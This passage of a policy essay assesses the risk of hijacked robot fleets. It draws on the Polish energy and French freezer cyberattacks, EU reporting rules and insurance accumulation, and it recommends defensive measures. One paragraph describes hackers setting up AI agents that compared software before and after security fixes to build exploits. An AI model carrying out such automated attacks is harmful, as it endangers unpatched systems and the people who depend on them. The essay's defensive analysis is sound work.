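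Real attacks on other equipment show how much early detection can help. In attacks on Poland's energy sector, intruders tried to run a wiper, a program that destroys data, at a heat and power plant. Decoy files that raise an alarm when altered stopped it twice, and the intruders spent about 50 minutes rebuilding it and trying again, according to IOActive's *Lessons from the Polish Energy Sector Incident* (2026). That could be long enough to disconnect a fleet of robots if somebody has already decided who may give the order. Smith and colleagues report that the priorities of players in RAND's exercises included having a detailed response plan before the crisis.

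### How many people are within reach

The number of people within reach per machine-hour is the sum of the time each person spends close enough for the machine to hurt them, divided by the machine's hours of operation. A delivery robot that has one person nearby for 15 minutes in every hour scores 0.25. A ward robot with four patients in reach scores 4. Many robots already detect people to avoid them, so makers could publish averages without releasing images. Cars need a different measure, because the distance at which a car can hurt somebody depends on its speed.

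This count would give more detail than x in the toll formula, which records only whether anybody is in reach. It would also show whether robots are moving into places where people are or just becoming more numerous. Humanoids are certainly becoming more numerous. China delivered more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, according to a Chinese industry body's figure reported by Reuters and repeated in Garlick's *Insurance wordings weren't built for robots that think for themselves*. Steady growth from 13,000 in 2025 to Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2030 would have meant about 23,500 worldwide in the whole of 2026.

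The industry body may use a broader definition of a humanoid than the earlier counts. But if the second half of the year matches the first, and shipments then grow by 81% a year, about 1.8 million humanoids will have shipped by the end of 2030. That is more than three times the 540,000 assumed in the estimates above. Each estimated death toll for that fleet would rise in proportion, with the high estimate reaching about 22,000. Both sides can accept this growth, so it doesn't favour either view by itself, but it makes the other five measurements more urgent.

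### What AI agents can do in a test range

A fair test would give an AI agent a product it hasn't seen, a copy of the maker's cloud service and a few hundred real or simulated robots. The agent would have to find a flaw, take over the fleet and make the robots move in a harmless pattern while a human team tried to stop it. The organisers would report every attempt, including failures, and how much help the agent had.

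Existing tests provide some of this evidence. At the DEF CON conference in August 2026, 16 teams tried a set of robot-hacking challenges and recorded 25 successful solutions, according to VicOne (2026), which ran the contest. At least one team solved each core challenge except an advanced one involving cryptography and firmware. These results show that skilled people can change a robot's behaviour in many ways. But contest organisers normally set challenges that somebody can solve, and the reported results don't measure control of a fleet. VicOne has since released a free add-on that lets developers try some of the attacks on simulated models of their own robots. A public range could build on it, though a simulation may not reproduce a hardware stop or a quirk in a real motor.

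AI agents are getting better at the early steps. Modern Robotics reports that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known logic bugs in a codebase without hints. According to EuroZprávy.cz's *Google*, in November 2026 Google described what was probably the first fully automated cyberattack. Russian-speaking hackers had set up AI agents that compared software before and after a security fix, worked out what the fix had repaired, and built attacks on systems that didn't yet have it. The targets were mainly French websites. The same method could be a serious problem for robots, whose owners often install updates late.

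IOActive claims that attackers no longer need the specialist knowledge that once protected robots, but its own account of the Polish attacks gives some reason for caution. A language model appears to have written one of the wiper's destructive functions, and the function's logic was backwards, which made the program slower than a simple one. An agent that makes mistakes like this could still break into a badly protected robot, but might struggle to direct thousands of them. Trials on the test range would show whether it could.

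### One at a time, or many at once

Both views predict that attacks injuring one person would probably come first, because they are far easier than hijacking a fleet. A stalker using a robot to injure somebody would therefore be only weak evidence of catastrophic risk, while a simultaneous attack that injured people in many cities would be strong evidence of it.

France recently had an attack of that kind on machines that aren't robots. On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, hackers took over refrigeration equipment at about 700 shops and changed the defrosting settings to make it heat up. The French cybersecurity agency counted at least 15 fires, according to ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026). TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* reports that temperatures rose above 50°C in some units and that the shops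 lost food worth tens of millions of euros. France blames Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iran calls the accusation "baseless", according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026).

The attack gives some support to each view. Somebody was willing and able to sabotage hundreds of civilian machines in one night, outside a declared war. If France is right about who did it, the attack also weakens the assumption that governments would use such access only to spy. But the reported harm was ruined food and fires, which fits the injury-and-property view. In the toll formula, the case is a reason to raise the estimates of f and of the chance that anybody attacks at all, but not of d.

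However, the attackers caused 15 fires among 700 shops, about one for every 47, by changing settings. Defrosting equipment is built to produce heat, so this rate is weak evidence about robot batteries, but the fires are a good reason to test whether a hijacker could make those batteries catch fire too.

A second wave in November hit more than 100 sites across Europe. It also affected cold storage at the French blood service, where staff quickly noticed the rising temperatures and moved some of the blood. France took four weeks to publicly blame Iran for the first wave, which is probably longer than the players in RAND's exercises could have waited.

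### What makers and employers have to report

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to tell the authorities about serious attacks. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker learns of the attack |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the maker learns of it |
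| Final report on a flaw that attackers are using | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the fuller notification |

The reporting duty covers products already on sale, so a maker must also report an attack on an older robot. Reports go to a national response team and usually also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In exceptional cases, the national team can delay sharing them with other countries.

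The reports will miss much of the evidence the table calls for. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in October 2026, says a flaw counts as "actively exploited" only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the owner's permission. Findings like those of Makris or tokay0 would therefore probably not trigger a report under that heading. ENISA plans to accept voluntary reports of flaws and near misses, but its platform can't take them yet. ENISA's first report on trends is due within 24 months of the start of the reporting duty, which could mean September 2028. A short public summary each quarter would be far more useful, especially if it gave the number of machines under hostile control and the number of people hurt.

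The Act also leaves out most cars, because the EU regulates them separately. UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to report the attacks they detect to their approval authority at least once a year. These reports aren't normally public, although the evidence matters more for cars than for any other machine.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, could make it easier to find out how many new robots have an independent stop. Nemko Digital, a compliance company, explains that under the regulation's "protection against corruption" requirement, connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard, and makers must secure control software against tampering. Regulators can ask for a machine's technical file, so they could use these files to count the new robots with independent stops.

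That count would cover only new machines, since those sold before January 2027 remain under the 2006 rules, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes. The technical standard meant to explain the new requirement was still a final draft in 2026, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. In CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), several industry associations asked the Commission in January to postpone the cybersecurity requirements until 11 December 2027. In August, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave January 2027 as the date the regulation takes effect. A further act, due by 2 August 2028, will set detailed requirements for AI that performs a safety function, such as a camera system that detects people.

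American injury data come from several systems. Employers must tell the workplace-safety agency, OSHA, about a death within eight hours and about an amputation or hospital admission within 24 hours. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has long used a sample of hospital emergency departments to estimate injuries from household products. NHTSA collects reports of crashes involving self-driving cars. All these systems deal mainly with accidents, and a hijacked machine can be mistaken for a faulty one.

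Injury report forms could add a question about whether someone else may have been controlling the robot, with "unknown" as a possible answer. Investigators would also need the robot's logs, preferably from a recorder that its main computer can't alter. Comparing the times of the injuries would then show whether people in different places were hurt in the same attack.

### What insurers could add

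The difference between the two views matters financially to insurers. Suppose a company insures 10,000 robots, and each injury claim costs $1 million. In one case, every robot independently has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a claim each year. In the other, the only risk is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a hijack that causes 1,000 claims at once. Both cases average one claim a year, but in the second the insurer could owe $1 billion at once, and several years of ordinary claims data wouldn't reveal that danger.

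Insurers call a build-up of related losses accumulation. They worry about it for cyberattacks in general because, as the Bank for International Settlements points out, one attack can hit many organisations at once. Actuarial Post's *Insuring physical AI* applies the concern to robots that share an operating system, AI model or supplier, but calls such scenarios speculative. Scenarios from the Lloyd's Market Association (2026) include an error by a self-driving car that injures its driver and a terrorist attack with an AI-controlled drone. Neither requires many machines to fail at once, so an insurer would need to add a fleet hijack scenario to test its exposure to that risk.

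Insurers have little claims history to work with. PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots* explains that the same robot can carry different risks in two warehouses, and that its software may change after the insurer has written the policy. Some insurers are already gaining experience, including China Pacific Insurance, which launched a policy in 2025 that covers humanoids for property damage and injuries to others. If insurers pooled anonymous claims from such policies, recording the time, software version and cause for each, they could look for losses that rise and fall together.

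Models of ordinary cyberattacks may be a poor guide to the losses from insecure robots. Actuarial Review relays researcher Tom Johansmeyer's argument that much of the damage from a cyberattack is reversible, which limits the losses. A company can restore its files from a backup, for example, but a death or amputation caused by a robot is permanent.

Insurance prices alone would be weak evidence, since they also depend on competition and lawsuits. The evidence would be stronger if several insurers with access to makers' security data refused to cover a fleet hijack, or set aside large reserves for one. They might still be wrong, but they would have their own money at stake.

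### Measures worth taking on either view

Some precautions would pay for themselves by preventing injuries, spying and lost service, so people can adopt them without settling the dispute. If the French shops lost €20 million, the low end of "tens of millions", the average loss was about €29,000 per shop. Losses of that size would have made better protection for the controls worth buying, even for someone who didn't expect mass killings.

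Every machine should have its own credentials, and the maker's server should check which machines each user may control. Attackers used the same method to break into more than 30 energy facilities in Poland, and IOActive found that reused credentials had made one compromised account a problem for a whole fleet. Separate credentials keep strangers away from a household robot's camera, and they can limit a hijack in a fleet of heavy machines to one machine instead of thousands.

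Makers should also limit how many machines a single account can move. A household needs to control one or two, and few employees need to move thousands. With a limit of ten machines a minute, an attacker would need almost 17 hours to reach 10,000, which gives the maker time to notice. The limit wouldn't stop somebody who had taken over the server that enforces it, so makers should test that case in their drills.

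An independent stop protects a worker from a software fault as well as from a hijacker. A motor no stronger than its job requires, as Vermeer and colleagues recommend, does the same. Owners should keep robots on a separate part of their network and install updates promptly.

The case for a central switch that lets a government halt every robot in a country depends much more on which view is right. The switch might save thousands of people if mass hijacking is a serious near-term danger, but otherwise it mostly gives attackers a new target. Anyone who gained control of it could stop every car on the road at once.
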